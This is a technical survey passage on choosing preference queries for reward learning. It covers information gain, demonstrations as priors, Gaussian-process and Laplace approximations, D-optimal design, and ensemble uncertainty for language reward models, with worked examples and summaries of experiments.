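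This flaw depends on the answer model. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) uses an approximation from Sadigh and colleagues that replaces $\sigma(z)$ with $\min(1, e^z)$. Under this approximation, both answers to an identical pair have probability 1, so neither removes any volume and the pair gets the lowest possible score. The proof that identical options are optimal doesn't apply here, because it requires the answer probabilities to add up to one. The approximation may therefore partly explain volume removal's early success, along with optimisers getting stuck before they reached the bad optimum.

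Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores in four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, a driving simulator, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm that reaches for a goal. For each task, they simulated 100 people with random reward weights and measured the average cosine similarity between the posterior samples and the true weights. Queries chosen by information gain led to faster learning in all four tasks, with or without the "About Equal" button, and the simulated people answered fewer of them wrongly. The advantage also held in the three tasks where they optimised trajectories continuously instead of choosing from a pool.

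Fifteen people did the driving and tossing tasks, and 12 worked with a physical Fetch arm. Each answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each method in random order. They rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks ($p < 0.005$). They also reported fewer pairs that they could not tell apart, and this difference was significant in driving and tossing. At the end of those two tasks, participants compared trajectories optimised for the two learned rewards and preferred the one from information gain ($p < 0.05$). The samples are small, but the ratings agree with the simulations and the formula.

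### Starting from demonstrations

A uniform prior wastes the first few questions on finding the right region. Palan and colleagues proposed DemPref, which asks the person to demonstrate the task first and uses the demonstration to form the prior:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\Big(\beta^D\, w^\top \sum_{j} \phi(\xi_j^D)\Big), \qquad \lVert w \rVert \le 1.$$

Here $\xi_j^D$ are the demonstrated trajectories and $\beta^D$ represents how skilfully the person demonstrates. Bıyık and colleagues usually set $\beta^D$ to 0.02 in their later experiments. The sampler needs only one extra factor in $g$, and its logarithm is linear in $w$, so the posterior still has a single peak.

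Unlike a full model of demonstrations, the formula does not divide by the $w$-dependent sum over all the trajectories that the person could have shown. Without this sum, adding a constant to one feature of every trajectory changes the prior, even though it does not change which behaviour is better. Designers who use the short formula should therefore centre their features sensibly.

In simulations by Palan and colleagues, ten queries with one demonstration gave the same accuracy as 30 queries without it in driving, 35 in a lunar-landing game and 20 in the Fetch reaching task. They ran each condition only eight times. More demonstrations did not always help. On the Fetch task, three gave worse results than one because poor demonstrations concentrated the prior on the wrong reward weights.

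Fifteen people then trained a physical Fetch arm in two ways, with five demonstrations alone or with one demonstration and 15 queries. They judged the robot better at the task when it was trained with queries, and they preferred that method for future use ($p = 0.02$ for both). They did not find that method significantly easier, even though many struggled to steer the arm. Several blamed the wait of about 45 seconds for each query.

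That study still used volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues later combined DemPref with information gain and argued that demonstrations should always come before queries. This is true for a single query, because the demonstration carries the same information whenever it arrives, and a program that already has it can choose a better query. For a longer series, the proof requires the greedily chosen queries to beat every alternative series, which greedy selection does not guarantee. In their simulations with one demonstration and 15 queries, putting the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better.

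### A shared library, and rewards without fixed features

By 2021, these methods differed mainly in interchangeable parts. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021) presents a Python library with separate modules for the human model, the posterior, the query score and the search. The library represents the posterior with samples, assumes a linear reward and works with any environment that follows the OpenAI Gym interface. Users can switch between volume removal, information gain and three other scores without changing anything else, which makes comparisons between scores fairer. Two of the other scores, maximum regret and Thompson sampling, are designed to find the best trajectory instead of the whole reward function. The library can also produce queries in batches to reduce waiting.

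A linear reward fails when the features are wrong or the person's taste is not a weighted sum of them. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* replaced the weights with a Gaussian process, a prior over functions under which the rewards of any finite set of options have a joint Gaussian distribution. Options with similar features still get similar rewards, but the reward can be a nonlinear function of the features. The loop stays almost the same, except that each posterior sample is now a list of reward values, one for each option, and the program computes the answer probability from the difference between two entries. It can draw these lists with MCMC or approximate their distribution with a Gaussian. The posterior still has a single peak, because a Gaussian prior times logistic curves is log-concave in the reward values. The main computational burden is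 factorising the covariance matrix, which takes work proportional to the cube of the number of options, so 1,000 options take about a billion operations and 10,000 take about a trillion.

Another toolbox, *POLAR* (2022), uses Gaussian processes throughout. It combines three earlier algorithms, one of which maximises information gain only within a region of interest, so that it avoids queries about clearly bad behaviour.

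### Scoring behaviour instead of weights

Cosine similarity between weight vectors is a convenient measure of progress, but different weights can produce the same behaviour. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Evan Ellis and colleagues let the designer supply a function $f(w, w')$ that measures how well two reward functions agree on the properties that matter, such as how they rank trajectories. The program then chooses the query with the highest expected agreement between two random draws from the updated posterior.

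That seems to require a new posterior for each possible answer, but reweighting removes the need. For $M$ posterior samples, the score is

$$S(Q) = \sum_{y} \frac{\sum_{m,m'} P(y \mid Q, w_m)\, P(y \mid Q, w_{m'})\, f(w_m, w_{m'})}{M \sum_{m} P(y \mid Q, w_m)}.$$

The products in the numerator are the particle weights after answer $y$, before rescaling. The program computes $f$ for every pair of samples once per round and reuses the values for all queries. Each answer takes $M^2$ terms instead of $M$. With 100 samples, that is 10,000 terms instead of 100.

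For example, suppose four reward functions are equally likely. They differ in two yes-or-no properties, and only the first affects the robot's behaviour. Query A reveals the second property with 95% reliability, so its EIG is 0.71 bits. Query B reveals the first property with 80% reliability, so its EIG is 0.28 bits. Query A has the higher EIG, even though its answer doesn't change the robot's behaviour. Now let $f$ be 0 when two reward functions imply the same behaviour and −1 when they don't. Two randomly drawn reward functions currently imply different behaviour half the time. That rate would stay the same after query A but fall to 32% after query B, so query B scores higher under the new measure.

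Ellis and colleagues tested three versions of $f$ with simulated answers. They used a synthetic task with 15 features, a feeding task where the reward moved from one robot arm to another, and a text task where it moved from a veterinary forum to a philosophy forum. In all three tasks, their scores beat information gain on the measures of agreement they used, by up to 85%. Contrary to their expectations, the version built to predict answers did better in the text task than the version built for a ranking-based measure, even on the ranking-based measure.

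All three tests transferred the reward to a different setting, and none involved people. The new scores could use examples from that setting to evaluate $f$, but information gain could not use them. So the results support the method for transfer, but they do not show how much it helps when a robot learns and works in the same setting.

### Correcting a posterior that is confidently wrong

A sampler reproduces any errors in the posterior it is given. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses one such error, which demonstrations often cause. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep the cup upright but forget to keep it away from a bystander. The posterior then encodes this lapse as a preference, and the program uses its early queries to correct the error.

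Their method takes a diagnosis of which features the demonstrations taught well and which they neglected, and uses it to edit the prior:

1. Draw Metropolis-Hastings samples from the posterior given the demonstrations, and fit a Gaussian to them.
2. Keep the mean and covariance for the well-taught features.
3. Make the distribution flat for the neglected features.
4. Pull the weights of irrelevant features toward zero, more strongly when a language model is more confident that they are irrelevant.

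The usual sample estimator then favours queries about the neglected features, because that is where the uncertainty is.

In simulation, a robot arm carried a utensil past a stove or coffee past a laptop. Each scene had four relevant features and four distractors, and the program started with ten demonstrations. Merker and colleagues ran each condition with five random seeds and scored each method by the true reward of the 20 trajectories that its learned weights ranked highest. Across 20 combinations of neglected features, the edited prior beat standard information gain by 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten. The gap was largest after four queries, at 30.8%.

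Fitting the Gaussian without editing it did worse than the standard method, so the edit must account for the improvement. Changing the score could not make up for the faulty posterior, since scoring queries only by what they reveal about the neglected features still did worse than using the edited prior.

Twelve people then answered queries about the coffee task, and the program redrew its samples after every response. The edited prior and a short message naming the neglected feature each significantly improved the learned reward, and the two together worked best. Participants found the queries easier with the message, but their overall rankings showed no significant preference among the systems. The study tested the queries under favourable conditions, because it gave the program the correct list of neglected features, used simulated demonstrations and told participants what the task required.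 An incorrect list would reduce the improvement.

In the simulations, the unit ball also made performance peak early and then decline when the message directed every answer to a single neglected feature. As the weight on that feature grew, the length limit forced the weights on the other features to shrink, and there were no answers about those features to counteract this.

### Where sampling stops working

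**Dimension.** The robotics experiments above use between 3 and 15 reward parameters. In four dimensions, 34% of the unit ball's volume lies within 0.1 of its surface. In 15 dimensions it is 79%, and in 200 it is nearly all, so more of the random proposals land outside the ball. Even for a well-tuned random walk, the number of steps between nearly independent samples grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and so does the computation in each step. With 4,096 text features and 1,000 answers, 100 independent samples would take on the order of 1.7 trillion multiplications each round, mostly in steps that must run one after another. Samplers that follow the gradient of $\log g$ scale better, and a single-peaked posterior suits them. Particles without Metropolis moves scale much worse, because narrowing each of 15 weights to a tenth of its range would leave one particle in $10^{15}$.

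The posterior can have several separate peaks when the reward is nonlinear in its parameters or when the answers come from people with different tastes. With a linear reward, logistic answers and a uniform or Gaussian prior, it has only one. Suppose there are two equally probable peaks, separated by a region where the density is $e^{-10}$ of its height at the peaks. The chain accepts a proposed step from a peak into that region about once in 22,000 attempts, so a chain of 10,000 steps will probably see only one peak. A query that settles which peak is right has an information gain of 1 bit, but if all the samples come from one peak and predict the same answer, the estimator gives zero. The chain's acceptance rate and effective sample size can both look healthy even when it has missed a peak.

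Starting several chains at different points can reveal a second peak, but the number of chains that end up at each peak does not measure that peak's probability. Tempering, which runs extra chains on flattened versions of the posterior and swaps positions between chains, can recover each peak's share of the probability but takes more computation. Posteriors over the weights of neural reward models have many such peaks, which is one reason some methods run MCMC only on the last layer.

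People in the DemPref study waited 45 seconds for each of 15 queries, or about 11 minutes of a session that took roughly half an hour. The sampler is unlikely to have been the main cause, since a chain of 10,000 steps with 15 answers and a handful of features takes well under a second in compiled code. Searching for new trajectories takes much longer because each trial simulates the robot's dynamics. Bıyık and colleagues left the Fetch arm out of their continuous-search experiments because its large action space made that optimisation prohibitive. Choosing from a stored pool avoids the wait but limits queries to trajectories generated in advance.

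## Replacing the posterior with a Gaussian

The Laplace approximation replaces the reward posterior with a Gaussian centred on the most probable reward weights, with a spread determined by how sharply the posterior falls away from them. Fitting this Gaussian takes an optimiser instead of repeated sampling with a Markov chain. The approximation also reduces the EIG of a two-way comparison to an integral over one variable, however many weights the reward has.

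### Finding the peak and its curvature

Take a linear reward, a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$ for each weight, and $\beta = 1$. (For other values of $\beta$, multiply every feature difference by $\beta$.) As before, $\psi_i$ contains the features of the chosen option minus those of the rejected one. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the posterior is

$$L(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \sigma(w^\top \psi_i) - \frac{\lVert w \rVert^2}{2\tau^2}.$$

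Let $p_i = \sigma(w^\top \psi_i)$ be the probability of the $i$-th answer under the weights $w$. The gradient of $L$ and the Hessian of $-L$, which is its matrix of second derivatives, are

$$\nabla L = \sum_i (1-p_i)\,\psi_i - \frac{w}{\tau^2}, \qquad H = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\psi_i \psi_i^\top + \frac{I}{\tau^2}.$$

The program then proceeds as follows:

1. Start from $w = 0$ or from the previous round's peak.
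2. Move to $w + H^{-1}\nabla L$, which is one step of Newton's method, and halve the step if $L$ falls. Repeat until the gradient is close to zero. The result is the peak, $\hat w$.
3. Compute $H$ at $\hat w$ and invert it to get the covariance matrix $\Sigma = H^{-1}$.

The gradient vanishes at the peak, so a second-order Taylor expansion gives $L(w) \approx L(\hat w) - \tfrac12 (w-\hat w)^\top H (w - \hat w)$. The exponential of the right-hand side is, up to a constant factor, a Gaussian with mean $\hat w$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. Swapping the chosen and rejected options changes the sign of $\psi_i$ but leaves $\psi_i\psi_i^\top$ unchanged, so which option was chosen affects the covariance only by moving $\hat w$.

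The two answers from the Metropolis example, $\psi_1 = (2, 0)$ and $\psi_2 = (1, -2)$, show the result. With $\tau = 1$, the peak is at $\hat w = (0.63, -0.39)$, where the answers have probabilities 0.78 and 0.80, and

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1.84 & -0.31 \\ -0.31 & 1.63 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.56 & 0.11 \\ 0.11 & 0.63 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The variance of each weight has fallen from 1 to about 0.6. With 4,096 text features and 1,000 answers, one Newton step takes about 40 billion multiplications, which a graphics processor can run largely in parallel. An extended Kalman filter keeps a similar Gaussian but updates it one answer at a time instead of searching for the peak again.

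### One integral per query

For a candidate query, let $\psi = \phi(A) - \phi(B)$. The reward difference $z = w^\top\psi$ is a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables, so it is also Gaussian, with

$$m = \hat w^\top \psi, \qquad s^2 = \psi^\top \Sigma\, \psi.$$

The answer depends on the weights only through $z$. The EIG in nats is therefore

$$\mathrm{EIG} = h\!\left(\int \sigma(z)\,\mathcal N(z; m, s^2)\,dz\right) - \int h(\sigma(z))\,\mathcal N(z; m, s^2)\,dz.$$

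Neither integral has a closed form, but both integrands are smooth, so quadrature, a weighted sum over a few fixed points, is enough. For $m = 0$ and $s^2 = 1$, the average probability of "A" is 1/2, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. The average entropy given the weights is 0.599 nats, so the query's expected information gain is about 0.094 nats, or 0.135 bits. Nine equally spaced points from −4 to 4 give this result to three decimal places.

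In the two-feature example, a program might offer a movement that is one unit faster and one unit further from the obstacle, so $\psi = (1, 1)$. This gives $m = 0.24$, $s^2 = 1.41$ and an EIG of 0.120 nats. If the faster movement passes one unit closer instead, then $\psi = (1, -1)$, $m = 1.02$ and $s^2 = 0.98$. The EIG is then only 0.079 nats, because the earlier answers have already partly settled this trade-off between speed and distance.

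Quadrature has no sampling noise, so it avoids the ranking errors caused by drawing too few samples. Almost all the remaining error comes from approximating the posterior with a Gaussian. For a choice among $K$ options, the $K-1$ reward differences are jointly Gaussian. With more than a few options, drawing samples from that Gaussian and using the sample estimator is easier than quadrature.

### Two shortcuts and D-optimal design

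When $s^2$ is small, the answer probability varies by about $p(1-p)s$ around $p = \sigma(m)$. Putting this variation into the earlier formula, disagreement divided by twice the answer noise, gives

$$\mathrm{EIG} \approx \tfrac12\, p(1-p)\, s^2.$$

A second shortcut starts from the entropy of the weights. A Gaussian's entropy is half the logarithm of its covariance's determinant, plus a constant. A new answer adds $p(1-p)\psi\psi^\top$ to $H$. If the peak stays where it is, a standard identity for determinants gives the fall in entropy:

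$$\tfrac12 \ln \frac{\det\!\big(H + p(1-p)\psi\psi^\top\big)}{\det H} = \tfrac12 \ln\!\big(1 + p(1-p)\,s^2\big).$$

| $m$ | $s^2$ | $\tfrac12 p(1-p)s^2$ | $\tfrac12\ln(1+p(1-p)s^2)$ | Quadrature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0.0123 | 0.0121 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.112 | 0.094 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.347 | 0.231 |
| 0 | 16 | 2.000 | 0.805 | 0.402 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.052 | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.105 | 0.095 | 0.103 |

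All scores are in nats. For $m = 0$ and $s^2 = 16$, both shortcuts exceed 0.693 nats, the most information a two-way answer can give. They use the slope of the logistic curve at a single point. The curve is steepest at $m = 0$ and flattens on both sides, so the shortcuts are too high there. At $m = 2$, part of the distribution lies where the curve is steeper, so they can be too low.

Both shortcuts increase with $p(1-p)s^2$, so they always rank single queries in the same order, which can differ from the correct one. For example, both rank the query with $m = 0$ and $s^2 = 1$ above the query with $m = 2$ and $s^2 = 2$, while quadrature ranks them the other way. Choosing the wrong query here loses only 0.009 nats, but quadrature takes so little computation that there is rarely a reason to use a shortcut instead.

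The second shortcut connects EIG to D-optimal design, an older idea in statistics. A query's Fisher information, $p(1-p)\psi\psi^\top$, measures how sharply its answer is expected to constrain the weights. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the total Fisher information, and the Bayesian version adds the prior term $I/\tau^2$ to that total. Greedily picking the query with the largest $\tfrac12\ln(1+p(1-p)s^2)$ therefore builds a Bayesian D-optimal design one query at a time.

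### Houlsby's closed form and the loss from each approximation

Houlsby and colleagues avoided quadrature by using a probit model, which replaces the logistic function with $\Phi$, the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. In bits, and with $h_2$ for entropy in bits, their formula is

$$\mathrm{EIG} \approx h_2\!\left(\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{s^2+1}}\right)\right) - \frac{C}{\sqrt{s^2 + C^2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{m^2}{2(s^2+C^2)}\right), \qquad C = \sqrt{\frac{\pi \ln 2}{2}} \approx 1.04.$$

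The first term is exact for a Gaussian posterior. The second approximates the entropy of an answer with probability $\Phi(z)$ by the bell curve $\exp(-z^2/(\pi \ln 2))$, with an error below 0.003 bits everywhere. The average of this curve over a Gaussian has a closed form. The formula also works for logistic answers if the reward difference is first divided by 1.7, because $\sigma(z)$ is close to $\Phi(z/1.7)$. For $m = 0$ and $s^2 = 1$, this gives 0.089 nats, compared with 0.094 from quadrature.

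They derived the formula for Gaussian processes. If the reward function $f$ has covariance function $k$, then the reward difference $g(u, v) = f(u) - f(v)$ also follows a Gaussian process, and the covariance between two comparisons is

$$k_{\text{pref}}\big((u,v),(u',v')\big) = k(u,u') + k(v,v') - k(u,v') - k(v,u').$$

Any approximate Gaussian-process classification method can use this covariance to compute $m$ and $s^2$ for each pair. Swapping $u$ and $v$ reverses the sign of $g$, so the probabilities of the two answers sum to one.

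Houlsby and colleagues measured how much information gain each approximation loses. They selected queries with the approximate score, then calculated their true information gain by extensive Monte Carlo sampling. The loss is the percentage by which the selected query's information gain falls below that of the best query in the pool.

| Posterior | Entropy by Monte Carlo | Entropy by the bell curve |
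|---|---|---|
| MCMC samples | 0% | 0.16% |
| Expectation propagation | 7.5% | 7.4% |
| Laplace approximation | 41.6% | 40.5% |

The closed form loses almost no information, and nearly all of the loss comes from the Gaussian approximation. Expectation propagation also produces a Gaussian, but it refines one factor per answer until the means and variances match, instead of relying on the curvature at the peak as Laplace does. It lost much less information than Laplace, and the paper's experiments used it. These figures show that the choice of Gaussian can matter far more than the formula for the score, but they come from one cancer classification dataset, so they do not show how much a preference model with a few features would lose.

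### Fisher information over language model features

The linear formulas extend to a neural reward model if the program treats its last layer as a linear reward and the inputs to that layer as fixed features. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) applied D-optimal selection to these features in *Reviving The Classics*. Their reward model was a small network with three hidden layers, and its input was a language model's embedding of a prompt and response. They retrained the whole network after each batch of answers, so the features changed from round to round.

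Finding the batch with the largest determinant is a combinatorial problem. Shen and colleagues gave every candidate pair a weight of 1 and kept the pairs for which the derivative of the determinant with respect to the weight was largest. This derivative is proportional to $p(1-p)\,\psi^\top M^{-1}\psi$, where $M$ is the Fisher information of the entire pool. The rule is fast, but it ignores overlap within the batch. Two nearly identical pairs get nearly identical scores, even though asking one makes the other less useful.

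The experiments tested eight selection methods on the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless datasets, with embeddings from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3-8B. In each round, the program drew 500 prompts and chose 125 to 1,000 comparisons from 20,000 candidates. Existing reward models judged which response was better in each comparison. The tests measured how well the learned reward ranked 500 responses to each of 2,000 new prompts, and how good its top choice was.

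Over five random seeds, D-optimal selection led to faster and steadier learning than the alternatives, which included picking the most uncertain answers and BatchBALD, a method that estimates the joint information gain of a batch using a Bayesian neural network. This held with and without the information from earlier answers, and smaller batches worked better. BatchBALD's performance also depends on the quality of its approximate posterior, so the comparison doesn't show that the determinant is a better target than EIG. Shen and colleagues suggest that fitting the earlier layers by maximum likelihood may make their method more robust than a full Bayesian treatment.

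A last-layer Gaussian can also guide queries without EIG. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, computed the exact Hessian for the roughly 512 parameters in the last layer of a reward model based on Pythia-70M. They draw a reward function from the Gaussian and choose the response it scores highest as the first response. They choose the second by a weighted mix of how likely it is to win and the variance of the probability that the first response beats it. The variance score resembles EIG without the correction for answer noise.

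With 1,400 comparisons and three runs, an equal mix predicted 59.7% of held-out preferences correctly, compared with 59.6% for variance alone and 56.1% for randomly selected pairs. With 3,500 comparisons, the best setting reached 63.5%, compared with 58.7% for variance alone and 54.9% for random selection. Because that setting gave the variance no weight and Cercola and colleagues ran this experiment only once, the larger gain is weak evidence for selecting uncertain comparisons. Random selection also became less accurate with more data, which suggests that the results vary considerably from run to run. A separate reward model supplied the answers. Training adjusted about six million parameters, so the Gaussian covered only a small part of the uncertainty.

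The last-layer method scales better than a Gaussian process. On a ten-dimensional test function, the Gaussian-process baseline ran out of memory after 650 queries, while the last-layer method completed all 4,000.

### Learning the sign instead of the weights

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) argues that if the reward model only has to predict which option people prefer, the goal should be to get the sign of $m$ right for every pair, not to shrink overall uncertainty. The table of shortcuts shows the difference. The query with $m = 2$ and $s^2 = 1$ has an EIG of 0.054 nats, but its sign is already about 98% certain. The query with $m = 0$ and $s^2 = 0.1$ has an EIG of only 0.012 nats, but its sign is completely undecided.

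The design objective is to divide the budget among the queries so as to minimise the largest value of $s/|m|$ over all pairs, where $m$ is the true reward difference. The true differences are unknown, so the algorithm works in rounds. In each round it estimates them, drops the pairs whose signs are settled, and computes a new division for the rest. At the end it asks all the queries from every round again, because the guarantee for the final model requires answers to queries that were not chosen adaptively. This repetition would be expensive with human annotators.

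The extra effort yields a guarantee that depends on how hard the particular problem is. Suppose there are $d$ separate weights, and every reward difference is 1 except for one small difference $\epsilon$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a rule that always asks about the most uncertain pair needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ answers, while a simpler greedy rule from the same paper needs about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With $d = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, these are 10,000 and 200. The greedy rule picks the pair for which the confidence width minus $|m|$ is largest, so it stops asking about a pair once its confidence interval excludes zero.

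Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on recorded human choices from the Anthropic dataset, using fixed Gemma 2 embeddings, a linear reward and batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, rewards learned with the greedy rule predicted held-out choices better than those learned with five alternatives. D-optimal selection did well early but improved slowly, while picking the pairs with the smallest estimated $|m|$ started slowly and nearly caught up. The learned rewards were also used to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and two other reward models gave higher average scores to the responses chosen with the greedy rule's rewards. Its lead over D-optimal selection was small, and some confidence intervals included zero.

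This smaller gain is unsurprising, because picking the wrong winner between two nearly tied responses lowers accuracy but barely reduces the quality of the chosen response. The sign of the reward difference is a sensible target for a classifier, but a reward model that guides further training also needs to get the size of large differences right.

### Where the Gaussian is wrong

**Few or one-sided answers.** The curvature at the peak describes the whole posterior only if the posterior is roughly symmetric. *Multimodal Information Gain in Bayesian Design of Experiments* (Long, 2021) gives an error in the EIG that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ under Gaussian noise, where $n$ is the number of repeated observations. With few answers, the prior has a large influence. The table below shows a one-weight reward and a comparison with $\psi = 1$ that a person answers several times.

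| Answers for "A" | Prior variance | Exact mean and standard deviation | Laplace mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100 | 9.25, 5.77 | 4.67, 4.22 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 1.24, 0.74 | 1.18, 0.73 |
| 15 of 20 | 100 | 1.16, 0.54 | 1.10, 0.52 |

The answers in the first row are perfectly separable, meaning that some reward weights agree with all of them, so only the prior limits the size of the weights. The exact posterior rises steeply near zero and has a long upper tail. The Laplace approximation is symmetric around the peak and gives a 13% chance that the weight is negative, when the correct figure is 0.1%. As a result, the estimated information gain from a sixth repetition of the same comparison is 0.26 nats instead of 0.034. A program that relied on this estimate could keep asking a question that the person has already answered consistently.

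Answers are usually separable with language model features. If there are fewer answers than features and the answers' feature differences are linearly independent, some weight vector fits every answer. Most datasets with 1,000 answers and 4,096 features meet these conditions. The prior variance, or the equivalent weight penalty in training, then largely determines $s^2$, so it needs as much care as the selection rule. A tighter prior can make the approximation accurate even when the answers are separable (second row).

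The robotics papers use a uniform prior over the unit ball, which has no curvature inside the ball and so contributes nothing to $H$. After one answer with $\psi_1 = (2, 0)$, the posterior peaks on the boundary at $(1, 0)$, where the gradient is not zero and the Taylor expansion fails. The Hessian is also zero along the second feature, which implies infinite variance for a weight that cannot exceed 1. One remedy is a Gaussian prior with the same variance as the uniform one, $1/(d+2)$ per weight in $d$ dimensions. This prior still allows some weights outside the ball, so MCMC is the better choice for a designer who needs a strict limit.

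When the posterior has several peaks, a Gaussian centred on one of them leaves out the uncertainty about which peak is right. Long shows that with $K$ equal, well-separated peaks, this changes the information gain by $\ln K$ nats, or 1 bit for two peaks. He proposes searching for peaks from many starting points, fitting a Gaussian at each peak found, and combining the Gaussians in a weighted mixture. Each query's reward difference then follows a mixture of one-dimensional Gaussians, so quadrature still works. Importance sampling can also reweight samples from the mixture to correct for errors in its shape.

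This problem arises mainly with neural reward models. For these, the last-layer method avoids the other peaks by treating the learned features as certain. But the features are learned from the same limited answers and can be wrong in ways that $\Sigma$ does not include. Even within the last layer, wrong correlations in $\Sigma$ can change which query scores highest. Liu and colleagues note that optimal-design methods often rely on local approximations like these, and that nobody has fully studied how good they are when the reward model is a deep network.

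## Ensembles and other substitutes for the posterior of a neural reward model

A neural reward model learns its own features, so the designer does not have to choose them, but a Markov chain can't explore the posterior over all of its parameters in a reasonable time. Programs instead compute EIG from a collection of different networks, which they treat as posterior samples. Whether the resulting estimate is meaningful depends on why the networks differ.

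### Why a network is harder to sample than reward weights

Zhou and Biyik use small reward models with two hidden layers of 64 units each. For HalfCheetah, a simulated runner whose state has 17 numbers, this network has about 5,400 parameters. Suppose a person has compared 60 pairs of 50-step movement segments. Computing the likelihood of those answers takes 6,000 network evaluations, or about 32 million multiplications, and a Metropolis chain repeats this at every step. The number of steps between nearly independent samples also grows with the number of parameters, so drawing 100 samples would take on the order of 17 trillion multiplications after each answer. A network with a million parameters would need roughly 35,000 times as many.

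Even this estimate is optimistic because it assumes the posterior has one peak. Reordering the 64 units in a hidden layer leaves the rewards unchanged, so with two such layers every peak has more than $10^{178}$ copies. These copies are harmless because they all give the same answer probabilities. Peaks that fit the existing answers equally well but predict different answers to new queries are a problem, because a chain may never leave the first one it reaches.

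The sample estimator uses every substitute in the same way. The program adds up each network's predicted rewards along each of the two movements, and the rest of the calculation is the same as for reward weights.

### Separately trained networks

The networks in an ensemble start from different random parameters and are trained on the data in different orders. Some designers also vary the data between networks. Training and scoring each take $M$ times as much computation for $M$ networks as for one, although the networks can run in parallel.

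Ensemble members that differ only in their starting points are samples of training outcomes, not samples from the posterior. For example, a linear reward with a Gaussian prior has a posterior with a single peak, so every member converges to the same weights if training runs to the end. The ensemble then shows no uncertainty, even after only three answers. Neural networks converge to different weights because their training problem has many solutions, and the resulting spread has no guaranteed relation to the amount of data.

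Two changes bring an ensemble closer to a posterior. Bootstrapping gives each member a randomly reweighted dataset. If the weights have mean 1 and variance 1, the members' spread approaches the posterior's spread as data accumulate, at least for a well-behaved model with a single solution. The other change ties each member to its own random starting point. In linear regression with Gaussian noise, this can produce exact posterior samples. The program draws $w_0$ from the prior, adds fresh noise $\varepsilon_i$ to each observation $y_i$, and minimises

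$$\sum_i \frac{(y_i + \varepsilon_i - w^\top x_i)^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{\lVert w - w_0 \rVert^2}{\tau^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\tau^2$ the prior variance. Each repetition gives an independent draw. Neither preference answers nor neural networks satisfy these assumptions, but the penalty still has a useful effect. Where the data say little, members stay near their different starting points and so continue to disagree.

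### Many heads on one language model

Training several complete language models is too expensive for most projects, so the members of a reward ensemble usually share a pretrained model. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether such an ensemble could choose which summaries people should compare. They copied one pretrained model for each member, gave each copy a new random output layer, and trained every layer on preferences. For each member, they gave every comparison a weight of either 2 or 0.

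The main model had 417 million parameters. At each step, the program drew 16 comparisons from a dataset of Reddit summaries and requested the human label for the highest-scoring one, up to a total of 4,096 labels. Choosing the comparison on which the ensemble members' probabilities varied most did no better than choosing at random. Neither did choosing the least certain prediction, or a form of Thompson sampling, which bases the choice on one randomly drawn member. These results came from five training runs per method.

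A failure like this could come from the score, the dataset or the ensemble. To separate these causes, Gleave and Irving trained one model on all the human labels and used its predictions to generate new labels. They then knew the true answer probability for every pair and could measure the ensemble's error on each one. The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error was at most 0.36. It rose modestly with more members and larger models, while bootstrapping made no significant difference.

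The ensemble's average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated, meaning that events predicted with 80% probability happened about 80% of the time. But this tests only the average prediction. An ensemble of identical copies of one well-calibrated model would be just as well calibrated, yet every query would have an EIG of zero. Gleave and Irving suspect that their members were too similar because they came from a single pretrained model, and they suggest training several smaller language models instead, though they did not test this.

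Freezing the language model and training only small heads on its output takes less computation. With a 4,096-component representation of each response, a head with two layers of 128 units has about 540,000 parameters, so 20 heads have about 11 million, compared with billions in the language model. The program runs the language model once per response, stores the result, and passes it through every head.

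An epistemic neural network generalises this arrangement by taking a random index as an additional input that changes its output. In an ensemble of heads, the index is the head's number, but it can also be a random vector that a small added network combines with the stored features. Fixing the index gives one complete reward function, so drawing 100 indices gives 100 samples for the estimator without 100 separate heads. Training has to make the predictions for different indices agree where queries have been answered and differ elsewhere. The samples represent uncertainty in the added network only, because the stored features are the same for every index.

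*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of attaching uncertainty to a language reward model:

- 20 small heads on a frozen model, with an optional penalty that keeps each head near its random starting point.
- Eight sets of low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to the layers of the frozen model. Each set changes the features as well as the final score, so each response needs eight passes through the language model.
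- 20 dropout masks just before the output layer.
- A Bayesian linear head with a last-layer Laplace approximation.

The experiments started from Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or from versions with up to 8 billion that other researchers had trained on about 26 million preference pairs. They tested adapters and dropout, the two methods that need more compute, only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. After training on one of three preference datasets, each model predicted the preferred responses in the RewardBench benchmark. A prediction counted as confident if the reward intervals of the two responses did not overlap, and the overall score rewarded confident correct predictions and penalised confident wrong ones.

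The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads on one of the training datasets. The choice of starting model mattered more. Methods with frozen features did worse than adapters and dropout when they started from a general model, but improved greatly when they started from one already trained on preferences. This is expected, since these methods do not update the features.

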